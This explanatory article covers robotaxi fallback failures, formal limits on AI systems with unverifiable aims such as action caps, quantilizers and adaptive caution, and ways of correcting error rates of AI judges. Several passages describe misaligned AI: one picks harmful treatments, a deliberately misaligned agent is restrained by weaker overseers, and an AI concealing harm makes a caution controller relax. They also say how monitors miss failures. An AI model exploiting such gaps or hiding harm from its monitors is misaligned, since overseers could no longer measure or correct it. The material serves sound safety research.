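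Waymo responded mainly by giving its cars more information. A car with data showing that the power is out across a district has less reason to treat a dark traffic light as suspicious. The company said it was updating its cars to cross intersections with dark lights "more decisively", adapting the confirmation checks to its larger fleet, and improving its emergency plans and its training for emergency workers. Some of the checks presumably caught mistakes, so fewer checks could slightly raise the risk at each intersection. The power cut showed that frequent checks have risks too, but Waymo did not give figures for this trade-off.

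The update addresses only one common cause. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. A general limit on how many cars may wait in traffic at once, or a safe default for cars whose requests go unanswered, would not require engineers to foresee each cause.

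Another approach is to have several fallbacks and choose according to how much the car can still do. Cruise already had such a system for malfunctions:

| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits if necessary, then return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts safe driving at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
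| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop, away from intersections and other dangerous places |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

Grading avoids an abrupt stop for every small fault, but it also creates more ways to choose the wrong response. Cruise's collision response was graded too, and the car pulled over because its software had misclassified the collision. If the software can't reliably tell a frontal impact from a side impact, it is safer to use the same response for both.

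The malfunction system limited the harm in the Cruise accident. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement and made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which triggered a gradual stop. Koopman says the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. This fallback worked because it relied on wheel speeds rather than the software's mistaken estimate of where she was. A monitor is more useful if it doesn't get its information from the system it is checking.

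### The overall safety record

Waymo's strongest reply to concern about its fallbacks is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. By the end of June 2026 they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 crashes instead of an expected 1,026.

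Serious crashes are rarer, so the estimate is less precise. Waymo's safety dashboard reports 47 fewer serious crashes up to March 2026, a 94% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes compared with an expected 50. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction is probably at least 80%, even allowing for chance in such a small number. According to Quartz, analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

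This is good evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars on those roads prevents many injuries. Withdrawing the cars because their fallbacks are imperfect would probably do more harm than good. But the record measures crashes, so it would miss any harm caused by a stationary car delaying an ambulance. It also covers too few citywide emergencies to show how the fleet will behave in the next one.

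A good average safety record can also hide a bad fallback manoeuvre. The 2023 accident was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Even a perfect record over five million miles would be consistent with a true rate as high as one injury per 1.7 million miles, and would provide almost no evidence of what the car does after a collision. Koopman reports that Cruise's chief executive cited the company's overall safety record to justify keeping the fleet on the road after the accident. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident.

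Regulators can also limit where the cars drive without withdrawing them altogether. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one where a car tried to pass a moving police roadblock. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update covering closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic, as they had to in San Francisco when the traffic lights went out.

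## Limits on what an AI system may decide alone

California's freeway ban restricted Waymo's cars without requiring regulators to predict what the software would do. Researchers have proposed similar limits for AI systems whose aims nobody can verify. A designer can cap how often the system acts, cap how far its choices depart from those of trusted people, or make it more cautious each time it causes harm. Each method has a mathematical bound on a different quantity.

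### Capping how often the AI acts

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI choose which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients. The AI may be able to identify them from extra data, such as laboratory results. But its goals may either match the designer's or be completely opposed to them. The designer therefore fixes how many patients the AI treats in each group and lets it choose which ones.

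Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients would benefit from treatment. Without the AI, the designer's best choice is to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. If the AI treats 300 patients, an aligned AI with good enough data picks the 300 who benefit, for a payoff of 300, while a misaligned AI picks 300 who don't, for a payoff of −300. If the AI treats only 100, the payoffs are 100 and −100. With no limit, a misaligned AI could treat all 700 patients who don't benefit.

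If 700 of the 1,000 patients would benefit, the designer who ignores the AI treats everyone, for a payoff of 700 − 300 = 400. If the AI is allowed to exempt 300 patients, the payoff rises to 700 if it exempts the 300 who would not benefit, and falls to 100 if it exempts 300 who would.

In both groups, each patient left to the AI's discretion can raise or lower the payoff by 1. With no restriction on the data, any gain in the best case therefore comes with an equal loss in the worst case. A designer who gives fixed weights to the two cases gains nothing from a compromise, and should ignore the AI if the worst case has more than half the weight and otherwise rely on it fully. A designer who uses minimax loss also ignores the AI. One who uses minimax regret compromises by letting the AI treat 150 patients in the first group, which forgoes 150 if the AI is aligned and loses 150 if it isn't.

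### Restricting what the AI sees

The designer can do better by choosing which data the AI receives. In the model, the designer knows the lowest and highest chance of benefit that each kind of data could reveal for any patient. If most patients in a group would not benefit, the designer should allow data that can show a patient is certain to benefit, but may want to exclude data that can show a patient is certain not to benefit. The table applies this to the group in which 300 of 1,000 patients benefit.

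| Lowest chance of benefit the data can reveal | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Possible gain per unit of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 300 | −300 | 1.00 |
| 12.5% | 200 | 200 | −150 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 125 | 125 | −75 | 1.67 |

In the second row, even a hostile AI can't find patients with less than a 12.5% chance of benefit, so 25 of the 200 it treats benefit anyway. The same limit means an aligned AI can identify only 200 of the 300 patients who would benefit. The other 100 are among the 800 it leaves untreated. If most patients in a group would benefit, the designer should instead limit how strongly the data can point to benefit.

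Restricting data helps most in groups where about half the patients would benefit. If the data contain little information about such a group, a hostile AI can only pick patients whose odds of benefiting are close to even, which does little harm on average. Fudenberg and Liang describe a hospital where treatment would help 52% of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75 and 10% of older ones. With unrestricted data, the hospital should stop using the AI for all three groups once the worst case has more than half the weight. With the best restrictions, the cut-off by their formulas is 56% for the oldest group, 71% for the middle group and 96% for the youngest.

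The limit on treatments is easy to enforce because the hospital can count them, but the limit on data is harder because the designer has to know how conclusive the data could be without knowing how they relate to benefit. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how a designer would work this out. A capable AI might infer a diagnosis from a combination of harmless-looking measurements, and the true probabilities would then lie outside the range the designer assumed.

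The model also assigns the same loss to every wrong treatment. When an AI approves payments or changes software, some actions can do far more harm than others, so a limit on the number of actions would not limit the loss.

### Choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

A quantilizer limits how likely each action is. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by its own score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that part at random. For example, with *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer could draw 10,000 actions from the trusted distribution and choose at random among the 100 with the highest scores.

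Let *P*(*a*) be the trusted probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's. Actions below the cut-off have a *Q* of zero. Actions above it keep their trusted probabilities, divided by *q* so that they add up to 1. No action is therefore more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*)/*q*.

If *c*(*a*) is a cost that is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all actions gives

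Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if the designer does not know which actions are costly or why the AI ranks them highly.

Suppose people take a certain action once in 10,000 times, and it does 1,000,000 units of harm each time. If their other actions do no harm, the expected harm per action is 100 units. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10,000 units. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest score. The table shows the worst case, in which that action is the harmful one and the maximiser takes it every time.

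| Rule | Expected cost per use | Chance of at least one disaster in 100 uses | In 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the trusted distribution | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Maximiser | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The bound limits only expected cost, so a single use can still incur the full cost of 1,000,000. The bound is also useless if *q* is too small. At *q* = 0.0001, the quantilizer may take the costly action every time.

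The cap applies to good ideas as well as bad ones. If people would think of a good plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000. The cap lowers the expected score much less when good actions are common. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, imitation averages 50 and this quantilizer averages 99.5. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee on expected harm achieves a higher expected score. To keep that guarantee however harmful each action turns out to be, a rule can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under imitation, so the best it can do is give the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

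One objection is that an AI with limits on its own actions could start another program without those limits. MIRI replies that a quantilizer rarely takes such a step if the trusted distribution rarely includes it. A long series of ordinary steps is harder to guard against. Suppose a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 makes 20 separate decisions. Each step is at most twice as likely as under the trusted distribution, but a particular sequence of 20 can be about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. The cap on each step therefore gives little protection when the harm comes from the whole sequence, as when 20 innocent-looking edits together create a security hole. The designer could apply the quantilizer to whole plans instead, but would then need a trusted distribution of plans.

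### Whether the trusted distribution is safe

The quantilizer's bound is useful only if the trusted distribution has a low expected cost, and a good average result does not guarantee a low expected cost. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. The average effect is zero, but the expected cost, which ignores the benefits, is 500. With *q* = 0.5 the bound is 1,000, and the quantilizer's expected cost reaches it if the harmful half has the higher scores.

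Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that quantilization has the best guarantee when the score may overrate actions by any amount but can underrate them only to a limited extent. If the score can underrate them by any amount, either imitation or maximising has the best guarantee.

He also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, so a program trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximisers at all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. A small *q* also leaves little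 data to learn from, since 1% of the 380 human games in the pinball data is about four.

Designers rarely have the trusted distribution, so they usually train a model to imitate it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can undo the protection. The paper studies a related limit, common in training language models, which penalises a system for departing from an imitation of people. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take, so it gives those actions some probability, which a system seeking a high score can exploit.

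The same problem affects quantilizers. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make an action up to 100 times as likely as the imitator does. If people would never take a harmful action but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the quantilizer may take it 1% of the time, when with a perfect imitator it never would. In Cohen and colleagues' theory, more training data reduces the problem extremely slowly because new kinds of situation keep arising. They trained a language model with this kind of penalty and found that it exploited the imitator's uncertainty, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, although the exact version would take too much computation to run.

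Another option is to start from a system that already has an acceptable record. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses that record to cap how much more likely a new system may be than the old one to take any action. If the new system would take an action five times as often, the method counts the recorded loss from that action five times. It starts with a low cap and raises it as long as the estimated loss, plus an allowance for uncertainty, stays within the user's tolerance. A program enforces the cap by rejecting some of the new system's proposals at random.

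This assumes that the world responds to each action as it did before, and the guarantee again covers expected loss. But the limit need not prevent much useful work. In tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that could not work.

### Raising caution after each loss

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust a system's caution as they see how its decisions turn out, without needing a trusted distribution. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the method to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They write the rule as

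λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where λₜ is the level of caution at step *t*, ℓₜ is the loss at that step on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the target for the average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 1% and η at 0.1, a loss of 1 raises caution by 0.099 and each step without a loss lowers it by 0.001.

Adding up the updates over *T* steps cancels the intermediate levels of caution and leaves

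λ_T₊₁ − λ₁ = η × (total loss − α*T*).

Dividing by η*T* and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λ_T₊₁ − λ₁)/(η*T*).

The average loss can therefore exceed the target only if caution has risen, and a limit on caution limits the excess. To get this limit, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the system is "eventually safe". This means that if caution stays above some level λ_safe for *K* steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than the target. Caution can then never rise more than *K*η above λ_safe, so

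average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + *K*)/*T*.

The proof requires no other assumption about the world, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the events. But it is loose at first. Suppose caution starts at 0, λ_safe and *K* are both 1, and α and η are the same as before. The bound then allows up to 12 losses of 1 in the first 100 decisions, 21 in the first 1,000 and 111 in the first 10,000.

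In Overman and Bayati's version, several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each action the agent is considering. Actions that the overseers score differently from a safe default incur a penalty that grows with λ. In tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. The rate of violations closely matched the target in these tests and in a set of text-based games.

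That result shows how the method uses its allowance. The system becomes less cautious whenever nothing goes wrong, so it takes more and more risk until something does. This is sensible for a factory robot, which can run the conveyor belt faster until it drops 5% of the items, as in one of Lekeufack and colleagues' simulations. But when the loss is a disaster, the same process makes the system less cautious until one happens.

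In their simulation, a robot crossed a busy area with foot traffic taken from drone recordings. Its target was to stay at least 2 metres from the nearest person on average, which it could meet while sometimes coming closer.

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Average distance from nearest person | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
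| Adjusts caution slowly (η = 50) | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusts caution faster (η = 100) | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Always very cautious | Never | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

The robot that adjusted slowly easily met its target but still hit someone. Even the planner that ignored people had a good average distance. Faster adjustment prevented the collision in this scene, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it always will.

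The method also depends on the default being safe. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars became more cautious by waiting, and the waiting caused harm. In such a case, there may be no level of caution that brings the loss below the target.

The controller must also observe the losses, and it does so only after the system has acted. If a monitor randomly misses half the losses and records those as zero, the recorded average can meet a 1% target while the true average is 2%. If the AI completely conceals one kind of harm, the controller counts each instance as a success and becomes less cautious.

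A designer can avoid learning from live losses by testing the system before deployment. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones, uses past cases that people have labelled harmful or harmless to set a risk threshold above which the agent may not act alone. The threshold is reliable only if future cases resemble the past ones. The guarantee might limit the harmful actions carried out to an average of 1% of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the safeguard blocks. If the safeguard blocks half, up to 2% of the actions carried out could be harmful.

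### Harms that do not average out

A designer who cares most about severe harm can limit the average of the worst losses instead of the average of all losses. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method in this way and tests it on investment portfolios and on toxic output from language models. The guarantee tightens more slowly than the one for the average of all losses. With 100 times as many decisions, the permitted excess over the target falls by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

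Limiting the average loss across the worst 1% of decisions doesn't prevent the first disaster. For 10,000 decisions, the worst 1% is 100 decisions. If one of them is a disaster with a loss of 1 and the other 99 have no loss, their average loss is 0.01, or 1%, which would meet a 5% target.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and learn by trying more or less everything. For irreversible mistakes, the paper multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision instead of averaging losses. A system with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one, although its average loss of 0.01% would satisfy almost any target. Keeping the total risk over those 10,000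 decisions to 1% would require a risk of about one in a million per decision.

This standard is much stricter than the usual one for learning algorithms, which requires only that total regret grow more slowly than the number of decisions. An algorithm that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in a million is improving by the usual standard, since its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if one mistake is fatal, the algorithm cannot continue long enough to improve. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires total regret to approach zero as the planned number of decisions grows.

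Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn, the system can act alone in situations similar to ones where the mentor has already advised it, and ask for help in the rest. Over time, both the risk of catastrophe it adds and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approach zero.

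This lets the system keep doing most of its useful work, but only if the mentor's advice is safe and the system can tell which situations are similar. Cruise's software treated a pedestrian under the car as though she were beside it, and a system that makes that kind of mistake won't request help. Help must also arrive in time, which it did not for many of Waymo's cars during the power cut.

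## Correcting the error rate of an AI judge

A rule that makes an AI system more cautious after each loss works only if someone notices the losses. People can't read everything a widely used system produces, so developers often have a second AI model, called an AI judge, check the outputs. The judge receives each output with instructions for assessing it and labels it good or bad. These labels measure how often the system misbehaves, whereas capability tests before release measure what it could do.

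Developers commonly report the share of outputs the judge flags as if it were the true share of bad outputs. A plug-in rule corrects this flag rate using estimates of the judge's accuracy. A much cruder alternative is to put an upper bound on the true rate, which requires only a lower bound on the share of bad outputs the judge catches.

### From the flag rate to the true rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of bad outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs it leaves unflagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 80 of the bad outputs and 45 of the 900 good ones, so the flag rate is 12.5%, although the true rate of bad outputs is 10%.

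In general,

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is valid if the sensitivity and specificity are accurate for the outputs being judged, and if the judge flags bad outputs more often than good ones, which makes the denominator positive. Even then, the flag rate in a small sample can be too high or too low by chance.

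Suppose the judge flags 12% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.80. The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 12.8% |
| 0.95 | 9.3% |
| 0.90 | 2.9% |
| 0.88 | 0% |
| 0.85 | −4.6% |

If people check 100 good outputs and find that the judge cleared 95 of them, its true specificity could plausibly be between 0.89 and 0.98. The corrected rate could then be between 1.4% and 12.8%. A modest error in the specificity estimate can cause a large error in the corrected rate, as with the plug-in rule for interest rates.

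Negative rates occur in practice. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used an AI judge to measure how often four models recommended titles that were not in a catalogue. For films, people had labelled only three such titles, so one of the judge's two accuracy figures was based on three cases. Three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction matters most when bad outputs are rare, because most flags can then be false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to find how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. For this judge, the formula corrects a flag rate of 6% to 3.3% but leaves a flag rate of 20% at 20%, because missed cases and false alarms cancel out at that rate.

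### A cap that needs only a floor on sensitivity

False alarms can raise the flag rate but never lower it. The flag rate is therefore at least the sensitivity multiplied by the true rate, which means that

true rate ≤ flag rate/sensitivity.

A developer who doesn't know the judge's sensitivity can cap the true error rate by dividing the flag rate by the lowest sensitivity that seems credible. If the flag rate is 12% and the lowest credible sensitivity is 0.5, the true error rate is at most 24%. The cap holds for any specificity because the formula doesn't include it.

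Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used this reasoning early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody knew exactly how many infections the tests missed. He assumed a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95 and no false positives. If 10% of the people tested were positive, between 10.5% and 14.3% of those tested were infected. Allowing for false positives would remove the lower limit but leave the upper one unchanged.

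The cap is a simple rule with bounded error. Its uncertainty set contains every judge with a sensitivity of at least 0.5, and for all of them the true rate stays below the cap. But the cap can be far too high, since the true rate in the example might be 9.3%, 2.9% or zero. The cap also does little to show that failures are rare if the judge raises many false alarms. To show that fewer than 1% of outputs are bad, a developer with a sensitivity floor of 0.5 needs a flag rate below 0.5%, which is impossible with a judge that wrongly flags 5% of good outputs.

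The cap can fail if the floor on sensitivity is wrong. If the true sensitivity is 0.30 and the specificity is 0.95, a flag rate of 12% means that 28% of outputs are bad, which is above the cap of 24%. A developer who applied the correction with a sensitivity of 0.80 would report 9.3%, which is much further from the true rate.

A floor based on past performance may not hold when the models, the attacks or the judge's instructions change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges do worse on unfamiliar models and attacks, with accuracies of 45% to 58% in one comparison where guessing would give 50%. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose instructions contained mostly examples of acceptable answers accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 percentage points.

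### How precise the correction is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how uncertain a corrected rate is when people have labelled only a limited number of outputs. Let *f* be the flag rate among *n* judged outputs, *r* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. If people have labelled *g* good outputs and *b* bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

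[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*g* + *r*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*b*]/(*s* + *c* − 1)².

The three terms in the square brackets come from uncertainty about the flag rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 outputs and flags 12%, and people have labelled 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 9.3%, with a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. About 94% of the variance comes from the specificity, so having the judge read a million outputs would hardly reduce the margin. Lee and colleagues give a formula for dividing the labels more efficiently between good and bad outputs. For these 200 labels, the formula gives about 157 good outputs and 43 bad ones, which reduces the margin to 4.5 points.

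A simulation tested the method on a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Each trial had 1,000 answers to judge and 200 labelled ones, and there were 10,000 trials at each of 21 true accuracies. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. They estimated how often six models won, using a tenth of the human votes to calibrate the judge. Across 100 random splits of the data, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

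### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people label a random sample of the outputs. The developer subtracts the share that people call bad from the judge's flag rate in that sample, then subtracts this difference from the judge's flag rate for all outputs. The result estimates the share of all outputs that are bad.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200, it flags 28, or 14%, while people find 18 bad outputs, or 9%. The judge's rate is 5 points too high in the sample, so the estimated share of bad outputs overall is 12% − 5% = 7%.

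A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much influence the judge has:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flag rate for all outputs − flag rate in the sample).

The developer chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the best λ in this example is about 0.6, so the estimate is 9% + 0.6 × (12% − 14%) = 7.8%. If the judge's flags carry no information, the best λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by a number close to zero.

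The table compares the methods when the true rate is 9.3%, the judge reads 10,000 outputs and people label 200 of them at random.

| Method | Approximate margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 4.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 4.0 points |
| PPI | 3.5 points |
| PPI++ | 3.0 points |

The correction is less precise here than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than the correction in large random samples unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena data with only 40 to 50 labelled cases for each pair of models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction, which makes the correction's intervals almost useless to the developer because they cover most of the range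 from 0% to 100%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method between the correction and the cap. They estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This restriction adds some bias but reduces variance. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

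The method has no guaranteed limit on its error, despite its name. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, so each interval should miss the true error rate about a quarter of the time. Wider intervals would miss it less often but would also reduce the variance less.

### When the outputs change

PPI requires a labelled sample with the same mix of good and bad outputs as the unlabelled data. But developers often collect extra bad outputs for the labelled sample, because a random sample may contain too few to measure the judge's sensitivity.

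Suppose half of the labelled outputs are bad. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 42.5% of the labelled outputs, which is 7.5 percentage points too low. In ordinary use, where 9.3% of outputs are bad, it flags 12%. PPI would add 7.5 points and report 19.5%, more than double the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 9.3%, because sensitivity and specificity are measured separately on bad and good outputs and need not change when the proportion of bad outputs changes.

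Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this with 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. They compared the correction with their own method, which uses labelled examples to convert the judge's graded scores into expected human preferences. They varied one side's share of wins in the labelled set from 30% to 70%, while it stayed at about 51% in the test set. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while their own method's ranged from −14 to +14 points.

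When the two sets had the same mix, the rival's typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the correction. The authors' finding in favour of the correction is more credible because it went against their interest in their own method. PPI++ is usually better if a developer can have people label a random sample of the outputs in question. The correction is better suited to reusing an old set of labels with a different share of bad outputs.

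Reusing old labels also requires the judge to be equally accurate on the new outputs. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 9.3%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for the first model but 0.90 for the second, perhaps because the second has an unfamiliar style. The judge flags 16.5% of the second model's outputs. If the developer corrects this using the judge's specificity for the first model, the estimated rate is 15.4%, and the second model looks much worse than the first.

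Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two AI judges marked the answers, and Fiedler corrected the two models' scores using the same sensitivity and specificity for both. After correction, Gemma appeared to be 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 with the other. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen was more accurate.

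The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For the first judge, *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The lower value was a warning sign, because at that level an error of one percentage point in the specificity can change the corrected rate by about ten points.

Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval with the first judge was wide, from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated Gemma's lead, estimating it at 14 to 15 points with the first judge and 13 to 14 with the second.

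Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, with an interval, before sharing a calibration between them. A large difference in *J* is a reason not to share, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in *J* could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

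### A gate that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check, which they call the gate, decided whether each test conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The judge had detected many problems of this kind. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. The judge's scoring categories did not cover such faults, so it scored 113 of them under "brand voice". None of the notes affected the gate, because the developers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so a judge that detected more faults would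 not have changed the result.

If the flag rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives zero or a negative number, whatever the sensitivity. The crude cap is also zero until the developer allows for sampling error. When there are no flags in *n* outputs, the long-run flag rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 100 outputs the limit is 3%, because a system with a long-run flag rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of producing no flags in 100 outputs. Dividing that limit by a sensitivity floor of 0.5 gives a cap of 6%. With no flags in 3,000 outputs, the cap would be 0.2%.

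This allowance would not have helped with the ordering agent, because the gate's sensitivity was not at least 0.5. The gate caught none of the 23 known defects, so by the same rule its sensitivity to such defects was probably below 13%. It could have been zero, in which case the gate would give no cap. These figures come from one product, tested on an unusually high share of complicated conversations, so a similar gate might do better in ordinary use.

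Sampling error also matters when the judge flags some outputs. If it flags 12 of 100, the long-run flag rate could be as high as 20%, which raises the cap from 24% to 40% with a floor of 0.5. If it flags 1,200 of 10,000, the cap with the same floor is only about 25%. The floor should allow for sampling error too. A judge that catches 40 of 50 known bad outputs has a measured sensitivity of 0.80, but a prudent floor would be about 0.67. That floor applies only to bad outputs of the same kind as those tested.

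### When fresh human labels are better

People who can label a few hundred outputs could use the labels to measure the true rate directly, or to measure the judge's accuracy and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to its results. Lee and colleagues calculated which method gives the more precise estimate when the number of labels is large and the judge can evaluate unlimited outputs for free. The table applies their formula to judges with equal sensitivity and specificity.

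| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

For rare failures, the correction beats human labels only if the judge is extremely accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and none was accurate enough, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly found that an imperfect judge only sometimes beat direct human testing at checking whether a failure rate is below a set limit. It typically did so when it caught most failures and raised few false alarms.

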